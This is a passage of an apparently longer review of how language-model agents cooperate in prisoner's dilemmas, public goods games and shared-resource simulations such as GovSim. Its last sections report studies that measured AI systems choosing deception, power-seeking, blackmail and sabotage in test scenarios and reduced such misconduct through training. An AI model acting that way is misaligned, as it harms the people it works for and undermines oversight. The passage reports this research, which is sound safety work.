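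Affonso's human averages, both between 37% and 38%, fall near the middle of the models' range. But the prisoner's dilemma average comes from one-shot games, and people usually cooperate more when they play repeatedly with the same partner. In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with the same partner over 100 rounds, and 28.5% of the time when their partners changed. Claude Opus 4.6's rate is high but not extraordinary compared with 56.1%, while GPT-5 Nano's is far below both human rates.

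### Developers and generations

Cooperation depended heavily on who made the model. These are Affonso's rates for the three developers with the most models, from oldest to newest:

| Developer | Cheaper models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
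| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Among the cheaper models, cooperation fell from one generation to the next at OpenAI and rose at Google. Part of OpenAI's fall comes from comparing Mini models with the smaller Nano models, but cooperation among the Mini models alone still fell from 50.3% to 6.3%. The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about as much as GPT-4.1, given the margins of error, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. One version's behavior is therefore a poor guide to the next version's, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

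Affonso suggests that models learn similar logical skills from similar text, while each developer's post-training gives them a different tendency to cooperate. As evidence, he notes that the 25 models differed much less in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. His explanation is plausible, but he tested only finished models, not their base models, so he can't show at which stage of training the differences arose.

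The gap between cheaper and larger models is also less certain than it looks, because they faced different opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat. The nine larger models played only the programs, once each. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 50% of the time. Opus cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after the other player had cooperated and in 4.5% after a defection. If its opponents had cooperated only half the time, the same responses would have given a rate of about

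0.5 × 92.8% + 0.5 × 4.5% = 49%

after the first round. Its actual rate after the first round was about 68%, and Haiku's was about 37%, so more than half of the gap between them would disappear. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of the opponents, since a model that cooperates also gets more cooperation back from programs like tit-for-tat.

### The last round

The models Affonso tested ended their games in three main ways:

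- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, 56% of the time in round nine and 57% in round ten. It played the last round as if more were to come.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and 54% in round nine, but never in round ten.
- GPT-5 Nano never cooperated more than 3% of the time in any round.

Models from different developers didn't all follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61% to 32% in the last round, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to under 2%, much like the Gemini models.

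None of the three patterns matches people, who by Affonso's estimate still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop looks more like calculation than imitation. Affonso proposes that cooperation has become a goal in itself for Claude, since Claude's written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he can't rule out that Claude simply doesn't apply backward induction to these games.

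*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences in how models finish a game. It tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 over 20 rounds. Some kept cooperating to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round. The models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff, and cooperated almost every time. A model that only mirrored its partner would have defected against uncooperative partners in that game too, so these models must have taken the payoffs into account.

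### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Several studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's public goods game, in which players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens a round to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away.

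| Players | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
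| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The bottom five rows are OpenAI reasoning models, all of which contributed less than the four standard models. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. o1-preview and the highest o3-mini setting had only one run each, so their figures are especially uncertain.

Over the 15 rounds, o1-mini's contributions fell and eventually collapsed. o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens per round on its two lower settings, while contributions from o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting rose and fell. The standard models either started with high contributions or became more cooperative. People playing this game moved to the group with sanctions and contributed more over time, so o1-mini's decline did not match theirs, though it would look human in an ordinary public goods game.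 o1-mini also cited game theory and its own payoff in its written reasons. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice, but they fit calculation better than imitation of people.

Even Llama 3.3 70B, which contributed about as much as people, used rewards and punishments differently. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama gave about one punishment for every 17 rewards. All the other models also rewarded more often than they punished.

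Reasoning had an even larger effect in one-shot games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, each model made 100 separate choices in a prisoner's dilemma and 100 in a four-player public goods game where it had to contribute everything or nothing.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
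| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The study also varied how a single model reached its answer, to isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered at once, but in only 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced contributions by 58%. These results are stronger evidence that reasoning itself lowered cooperation.

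The study compares this with a finding that people who decide quickly in a public goods game are more likely to cooperate. Researchers still dispute what that finding means. Even if deliberation makes people more selfish, the models needn't have learned this from people, since a model could work out from the payoffs alone that defecting earns a player more.

When GPT-4o and o1 played together for ten rounds, GPT-4o came to contribute less and o1 more, but groups with two of each ended below 50% cooperation. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall, from about 3,900 points with four copies of GPT-4o to 740 with four of o1.

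Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the difference is much less consistent in later tests. Affonso compared versions with and without extended thinking and found that their cooperation rates differed by less than 6 percentage points. With extended thinking, the rate was slightly lower for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.3%, compared with 39.8% without it) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5%, compared with 28.5%). It was higher for DeepSeek-R1 (36.6%) than for DeepSeek-V3 (31.0%). But the models without extended thinking also wrote out reasons before choosing, so Affonso was comparing different amounts of reasoning.

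Step-by-step reasoning can still sharply reduce cooperation. When Bin Tareaf told the small open model Qwen3-8B to reason step by step in a prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points. But among leading models, whether a model reasons no longer predicts whether it cooperates. De Melo and colleagues classify Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 as reasoning models, and these include some of the most cooperative models in Affonso's comparison.

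### Models and people in the same game

Because human rates vary so much with the game, the best comparisons put models and people in the same one. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had 195 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4 and told them the other player might be a person or a machine. Some played GPT-4 as it was, and others played a version that first had to predict their next move. The second version led to slightly more mutual cooperation, and participants more often believed it was human. The experiment had no group of people playing each other, so it doesn't show whether either version cooperated as often as a person would.

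To learn more about GPT-4's own strategy, Akata and colleagues had it play against simple programs, including one that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then kept defecting for the rest of the game. Two cooperators get 8 points each, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. GPT-4 therefore earned 90 points over the last nine rounds, instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating, and the program earned nothing in those rounds.

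GPT-4 defected in every round even when told in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, so it wasn't just failing to notice that the program had changed. But when Akata and colleagues told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again, as people do when told the same thing. Unlike people, who cooperate more or less depending on whether it is the last round and how likely another round is, GPT-4 didn't change its play in response to either.

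People also care whether they will meet the same partner again. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier human experiment using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as players, telling the models to act like a human. Players were arranged in a ring, and each round they either cooperated with all their neighbors, paying a cost to benefit them, or with none. In one version players kept the same neighbors, and in another they were mixed at random each round.

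People cooperated more with fixed neighbors, whereas GPT-4 cooperated more when the groups were mixed. In larger groups with fixed neighbors, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50% of the time whatever the payoffs, but GPT-4 cooperated most when it had only two neighbors and the benefits were large. This resembles the human pattern, since people sustained cooperation when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbors. Han and colleagues ran each condition only five times, on models from 2024 or earlier.

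Gao and Raffo reached a similar result in October 2026 with five small open models: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen. Each played 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 with changing partners, with the choices labeled "blue" and "yellow" to make the game harder to recognize. People's cooperation fell by 28 percentage points when partners changed. The largest drop among the models was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. Llama cooperated somewhat more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

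Gao and Raffo ran each condition once per model, so the exact figures could easily change. Their prompt also asked the models both to behave like a person and to earn as many points as possible, instructions that can conflict. Still, the models' cooperation rates were sometimes above and sometimes below the human rates, so the models aren't simply too generous. Gao and Raffo cite *Nicer than Humans*, in which Fontana, Pierri and Aiello also report that some leading models cooperate more often than people.

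De Melo and colleagues compared models with people by pairing both with scripted partners. Half the partners were generous, always returning cooperation and often forgiving defection. The rest cooperated just enough to encourage the other player, then exploited that player. Before the game, players learned whether their partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. Claude 3.5 cooperated most overall, at 56.8%, and GPT-4o least, at 42.9%.

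Like people, all three older models cooperated more with generous partners, but the partner's strategy had a larger effect on the models. Excluding variation explained by the experiment's other factors, the partner's strategy accounted for 96% of the variation in cooperation in Claude 3.5, 72% in GPT-4o and 32% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 18% in people. By the same measure, reputation accounted for 66% in GPT-4o and under 2% in people.

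These percentages can exaggerate how strongly a model reacts. Two runs of the same model usually differ less than two people do, so a partner's strategy could change average cooperation by the same amount in models and people and still account for a much larger share of the variation among model runs. Whether the model reacts more strongly or its runs just vary less, a set of model runs is a poor substitute for a sample of people.

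### Why do the results conflict?

The same model can mostly cooperate in one study and mostly defect in another. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* when it didn't reason first, and it contributed 94% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. But it cooperated only 19.9% of the time across Affonso's ten games. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas but in only 43% of rounds against de Melo and colleagues' scripted partners.

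The opponents the models faced explain part of this. A model that returns cooperation and punishes defection will look generous against copies of itself and selfish against programs that exploit it. A one-shot test would have missed that GPT-4 kept defecting after an opponent defected, even if the opponent cooperated again, because GPT-4 cooperated in the first round.

Prompts also differ in the goals they set. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal, Han and colleagues told them to act like a person, and Gao and Raffo told them to score as many points as possible. But a stated goal doesn't always matter, since GPT-4 remained just as unforgiving when Akata and colleagues tried prompts with explicit goals.

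The type of game can matter more. Bin Tareaf's smallest Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but contributed all its tokens in every public goods game. An average over both games would not describe its behavior in either. Affonso's rates are averages across games, which may be one reason they differ from rates for a single game.

Larger models often cooperate more, but not always. In *The Memory Curse*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in at least 94% of rounds. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 16% of rounds when it saw no past rounds, around half when it saw between two and twenty, and 14% when it saw eighty. In Affonso's games, however, GPT-5.3 cooperated less than the much cheaper GPT-4o Mini.

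### Does a human-like average mean human-like behavior?

Four of Affonso's models came within two percentage points of the 37% human average, but they responded to other players very differently:

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
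| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |

Against a partner that copies the model's last move, the previous section's calculation gives long-run cooperation rates of about 32% for Ministral 14B and DeepSeek-R1, 13% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At most one of these three rates could match the human rate, even though all four models look about equally human in the overall average.

Average contributions can also match people's early in a game but not later. In the first round of Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven open models contributed close to the human average of half their tokens. By the tenth round, people typically contribute about 15%, and no model came close. Seven models increased their contributions, three kept them the same and one reduced them. Gemma 2 9B went from 50% to 99%.

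The match with people's average contribution in the first round may not result from imitating them. Qwen3-14B contributed half its tokens in the first round of almost every run, and still did so in the last round. A model that always picks the middle of the range matches the human first-round average but shows none of the variation among people.

Even a selfish player has reason to reciprocate in a repeated game, so responding to a partner doesn't prove that a model is imitating people either. Most of the models Affonso tested cooperated more after a partner cooperated than after a partner defected, as people do. Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection, which fits neither ordinary human reciprocity nor good strategy.

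Comparing fixed with changing partners is a better test, because people react strongly to the change and a model has to react in the same direction to pass. Averages can easily mislead here. Phi cooperated 28.0% of the time with a fixed partner, which is close to the human rate of 28.5% with changing partners, but people with fixed partners cooperated twice as often as Phi.

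## Do language-model agents exhaust shared resources?

Many do. Most of the language models that researchers tested in 2024 emptied a shared fishery within a month or two, and some models from 2026 still run a resource down when supply is tight. But a collapse alone doesn't show that a model copied human greed, because agents can also exhaust a resource by misjudging how much use it can sustain or by failing to coordinate.

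### A month in GovSim

The best-known test is GovSim, the simulation in which Piatti and colleagues set the lake game described earlier. Five copies of a model play fishers for up to twelve months, with instructions to earn as much as possible in the long run. Each month goes as follows:

1. Every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
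3. A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it.
4. The remaining fish double, and the next month begins unless the stock has collapsed.

In one month of a GPT-4 run, four agents caught 10 tons each and the fifth caught 9. That left 51 tons, enough to refill the lake. One agent still expressed concern about the thin margin, and another proposed a joint limit of 40 tons a month, which is stricter than necessary. If all five had taken 20 tons in the first month, they would have emptied the lake before they could talk.

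Piatti and colleagues also told the same game as a story about shepherds on a shared pasture and as one about factory owners polluting a river. Each model played each version five times. These are the shares of runs that lasted all twelve months:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
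| Qwen 110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

No other model, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5, lasted the full year in any run. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The differences in results between the stories still matter, because the arithmetic was the same in all three. A fixed level of greed can't explain why Claude 3 Opus usually preserved the pasture but never the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only one quantity, fish, while the other stories involve two, such as sheep and grass.

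### Discussion and a hint

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of discussion by removing it for the four models that had most often kept the resource from collapsing. The share of catches above the sustainable level rose from about 24% to 45%. The resource lasted about a month less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o agents sustained the fishery for all twelve months with or without discussion, but they sustained the river for 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without.

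They also tried a hint based on universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?" The hint was a sentence added to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer with the hint. The fishery lasted twelve months instead of one with each of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and the open model Mixtral. With Llama 3 70B, though, the pasture still lasted only a month.

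This is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than the name suggests, because the sentence gave the agents the sustainable catch, which was 10 tons each when the lake was full. The sentence may have helped because the agents considered what would happen if everyone overfished, because they no longer had to calculate the limit, or because all five now had the same number to aim for.

### What later tests found

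*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery game three times each with eight of the original models. The same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. Of the newer models added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year and caught nearly as many fish as the lake could sustain. GPT-4o Mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted twelve months when given the hint.

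Curvo and colleagues then reversed the story, so that housemates had to spend time and money removing trash before the house became unlivable. The underlying mathematics was the same as in the fishery. Eight of eleven models lasted the full year in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Agents in the trash game sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the human custom of rotating chores from their training. They didn't test this explanation, but the result shows that a model can fail in the fishery and still succeed at the same problem in a more familiar setting.

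*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) tested newer models, though mostly small or cheap ones. It added a rule that each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round, and starves and drops out if its catch and savings can't cover that. Five agents need 35 tons a round, well below the 50 that a full lake can sustain. Even so, only 52.5% of groups completed all twelve rounds without an agent starving.

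The models fell short in different ways. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished and lasted only 2.6 rounds on average. Groups of Mistral Large 3 never overfished, and their fish stock never collapsed, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents remained at the end. Groups of GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time, but their total catch was exactly 7 tons per agent per round, which left almost a third of the sustainable catch unused.

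Scarcity exposed a problem in a different game by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds without talking. Their instructions were to keep their own electricity service going, and they knew that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. If the reserve holds *S* units and has capacity *K*, it regains

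*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

units a round, where *r* sets the speed of renewal. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full, at *rK*/4.

Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve's maximum renewal rate was at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 preserved it almost perfectly. When the maximum was 9.17, they effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided emptying it by using less electricity or by contributing more of what they generated during the day.

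### Rules that agents write themselves

Rehm mainly asked whether agents would do better if they could make their own rules. Earlier studies, such as *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), let agents elect leaders, but each agent still decided its own catch. Rehm's agents could pass binding laws. After each harvest, they discussed the situation and wrote proposals as short computer programs. The simulation tested each proposal on a copy of the game and showed the voters its immediate effects. A law that won a majority then ran automatically every round. It could limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member.

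Eight models each played five runs in three environments, with and without lawmaking. The outcome was whether the group completed twelve rounds without anyone starving. Expelled members didn't count as starved.

| Environment | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35 tons) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Pressure | falls to 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
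| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, lawmaking raised survival by 22.5 percentage points. This difference is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.211). The effect also varied by model. With lawmaking, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from no successful runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. The groups overfished in about a fifth of rounds with or without laws.

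Under fatal scarcity, the advantage almost vanished. A sustainable catch of 28 tons feeds only four of the five agents, so even if all five show restraint, they can't all stay fed without savings. Unlike in an ordinary social dilemma, the group has to build up savings, lose a member or let someone starve.

Agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. Laws whose preview named a member to be expelled made up 16.9% of all proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then had agents vote on versions of one real law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named a member who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Most agents who voted on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their written reasons, so they usually understood the law.

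Letting the agents reason at length raised survival under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, and so did starting the group with 100 tons in a common treasury. The successful groups that reasoned at length all survived by reducing their membership, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members by sharing out the savings.

### Norms without a payoff formula

Agents in GovSim learn from the prompt how the fish reproduce and how much each ton earns. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves out such details, because people often have to learn from experience how much use a resource can sustain. Its agents chose how much effort to put into fishing, consumed a fixed amount each round and starved if their wealth ran out. They could pay to punish others, see how some of the others had done,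 and vote on a group norm.

Each agent began with an altruistic motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations," or a selfish one about catching as much as possible. When fish reproduced slowly, the larger models lasted longer with altruistic mottos, while the smaller models collapsed early with either kind. When fish reproduced quickly, the smaller models often did better with selfish mottos, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds.

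Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models with parts of the system removed. Groups that could neither learn from others' results nor vote on a norm lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from others lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Voting alone worked especially well for groups with selfish mottos, which lasted 38 rounds. Learning from others was less reliable, possibly because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most, even if that catch was unsustainable.

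### Greed, miscalculation or failed coordination?

Agents can overfish for three different reasons, and the final stock looks the same in each case. A greedy agent knows the sustainable catch and exceeds it to earn more. Another agent may get the sustainable catch wrong or never work it out. A third may know the limit and be willing to respect it, but overfish because it doesn't expect the others to do so.

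Piatti and colleagues came closest to isolating miscalculation. They asked each model to work out the largest sustainable catch per fisher, and separately asked it how much it would catch, with no discussion beforehand. These are the shares of acceptable answers for the fishery:

| Model | Calculated the limit when told everyone catches the same | Calculated the limit without being told this | Chose a catch within the limit |
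|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98% | 71% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 76% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9% | 3% | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku could hardly ever calculate the limit, so miscalculation is a plausible cause of its collapses. Llama 3 70B could calculate the limit but almost never acted on it. When the hint gave it the limit, it preserved the fishery in every run, although overfishing was as profitable as before. That suggests a simpler cause than greed or distrust of the other fishers. The model may not have done the calculation when deciding what to catch. Piatti and colleagues and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) both attribute most GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. This explanation fits Llama 3 70B if poor reasoning includes failing to use a calculation the model can do.

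When GPT-4o Mini agents emptied the lake in Curvo and colleagues' runs, all five caught exactly 20 tons. Agents trying to catch as much as possible would have asked for more, and the random allocation would then probably have made their catches unequal. Twenty tons is a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the agents seem to have divided the whole stock equally without accounting for the half that had to stay.

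A single greedy agent can still lead a group to exhaust a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to make money and not care whether any fish remained. The fishery survived in all five runs, but the pasture and the river never did. Groups without the newcomer had preserved the pasture in 20% of runs and the river in 40%. Rehm also found that agents voted in their own clear self-interest on expulsion. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

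There is less evidence that greed causes most collapses when agents don't receive such instructions. In Rehm's games, a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most about 1% of harvests, so overfishing usually came from several smaller excesses. In Gupta and colleagues' game with fast-growing fish, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the mix of altruistic and selfish mottos explained 2%. The small effect of mottos is only weak evidence against greed, because a motto may not change a model's goals much.

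The energy game shows that selfish players don't necessarily exhaust a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested players would act if each adjusted its strategy to the others'. Players who valued each later round at 95% of the one before preserved the reserve, while those who valued it at 90% drained the reserve about as badly as the language models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, but the researchers note that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews or failed coordination could each produce the same pattern. More reasoning greatly reduced Gemini's overuse but didn't help GPT or Grok, so the cause may differ between models.

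Discussion provides the best evidence about coordination, because it lets agents make agreements while the payoffs stay the same. In Curvo and colleagues' experiments, a group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o Mini agent lasted all twelve months. GPT-4o Mini overfished in the first month, then cut back after the others proposed a limit. With three GPT-4o Mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fish stock collapsed after a month, too soon for any agreement to help. But discussion can also correct a mistaken calculation, so these results don't completely isolate the effect of coordination. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion and the hint from GovSim, so agents can coordinate only by watching the stock and each other's past catches.

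A cleaner test would give a single agent its own lake. If it still emptied the lake, neither rivalry nor failed coordination could be the reason.

### Do people overuse resources for the same reasons?

People and language models both overuse shared resources, but the games used to test them are too different for us to compare survival rates. The players in Jusup and colleagues' virtual forest didn't know how many trees they needed to leave, couldn't talk to each other and could log only a limited amount each round. GovSim agents know how fast the fish reproduce, can talk after the first harvest and can empty the lake in one month.

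The collapses in human groups and GovSim groups seem to have different causes. In public goods games, people gradually contribute less as they respond to each other. A GovSim group that empties the lake in the first month can't be responding to earlier overfishing, because there hasn't been any.

The models in the energy game ran their reserve down over many rounds, more like the forest players. But the forest players tended to stick to their habits. The models couldn't have done this in the same way because they had no record of their earlier requests.

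Models also sometimes harvest too little. Mistral Large 3 and some altruistic groups in Gupta and colleagues' game let agents starve while fish remained, whereas no group of forest players finished with substantially more trees than the best level. The forest game didn't remove players who harvested too little, so they had less chance to fail in this way.

Talking and shared rules help both people and models conserve shared resources, but models seem to enforce agreements differently. In the long-lasting communities Ostrom studied, members monitored each other and punished violations. In the GovSim discussions, agents used only about 1% of their remarks to punish someone or make excuses for overfishing, and most to negotiate or share information.

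Gupta and colleagues checked their game against findings about people, such as the decline of cooperation when punishment ends. The check used simple programs rather than human participants, so it doesn't show that language models behave like people. Koster and colleagues' clones remain the closest AI match to people in a shared-resource game, and they learned from records of play in the same game rather than from text.

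## Can selecting the data or training further remove defection?

A developer who doesn't want a model to defect as people do can curate its training data or train it further. The simplest way to curate the data is to delete every defection, but this also deletes retaliation and leaves a model that anyone can exploit. Further training has made small models cooperate almost all the time, and one method also taught them to retaliate. But there is little evidence that such training carries over to very different games, and the studies that trained models on social dilemmas didn't test whether the cooperation survives later training.

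### Deleting defections from human records

Suppose a developer has records of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and deletes every defecting move before training a behavioral clone. In the examples that remain, people always cooperate, whatever their partner did last. The clone therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such a clone earns nothing over ten rounds against a partner who always defects, and the partner earns 50. A tit-for-tat player loses only the first round, and both players get 1 point in each of the other nine, so tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector 14. The defector could have earned 30 by cooperating throughout. Retaliation therefore makes constant defection a bad choice, but against the unconditionally cooperative clone, always defecting earns 20 points more than always cooperating.

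Deleting whole players instead of single moves can preserve retaliation, but this depends on how the developer chooses which players to delete. In a ten-round game, a tit-for-tat player cooperates once against a constant defector and ten times against a cooperator. A filter based on cooperation rates would therefore delete the tit-for-tat player who met the defector and keep the one who met the cooperator, although both followed the same strategy. Deleting players who often defected right after their partner cooperated would be better, because it separates exploitation from retaliation.

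Even a perfect filter for free-riders would do little to stop contributions from declining. Without the 23% of free-riders in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, the students' average answers come to about

own contribution = 1.24 + 0.55 × (average contribution of the others).

If everyone follows this line, contributions settle near 2.8 tokens out of 20, compared with 1.7 when the free-riders are included. A clone trained only on the remaining students would therefore take part in a similar decline.

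A developer could also train only on the groups that did well. But in Jusup and colleagues' forest game, just two of 31 groups finished close to the best stock, which leaves very little training data. Both groups also included about one aggressive logger, so the clones would learn that player's overuse along with the others' restraint. And if a developer kept only groups where everyone cooperated, the clones would have hardly any examples of how to respond to a defector.

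### Changing the text a model learns from

Curating data for a language model mostly means choosing its training text. Researchers have tested how text about AI systems affects a model's behavior, a question related to what models learn from text about people.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of text. For one model, they filtered out documents about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. For another, they kept everything and added synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. The additions made up about 1% of the text. The base models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios about matters such as deception and power-seeking:

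| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without documents about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added examples of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Another model, trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, made more bad choices before post-training but fewer than the unfiltered model afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to correct. If the same is true of social dilemmas, deleting every account of defection from the training text could be a mistake.

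Training on good actions alone may also work poorly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, keeping only the responses in which it refused. This reduced misconduct in tests, such as blackmail and sabotage, only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic reports that explanations also helped in open models. In Qwen2.5-32B, training on documents explaining the intended principles and then on examples of good behavior cut misconduct from 68% to 5%, and neither step alone reduced it nearly as much.

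None of the results reported for these experiments come from a social dilemma. The added and deleted text was also about what AI systems do, not how people treat each other. A model could learn from it never to blackmail an engineer and still contribute nothing in a public goods game. The results make it plausible that adding well-explained examples of cooperation would reduce free-riding, but someone would have to test that directly.

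### Training on forward-looking reasoning

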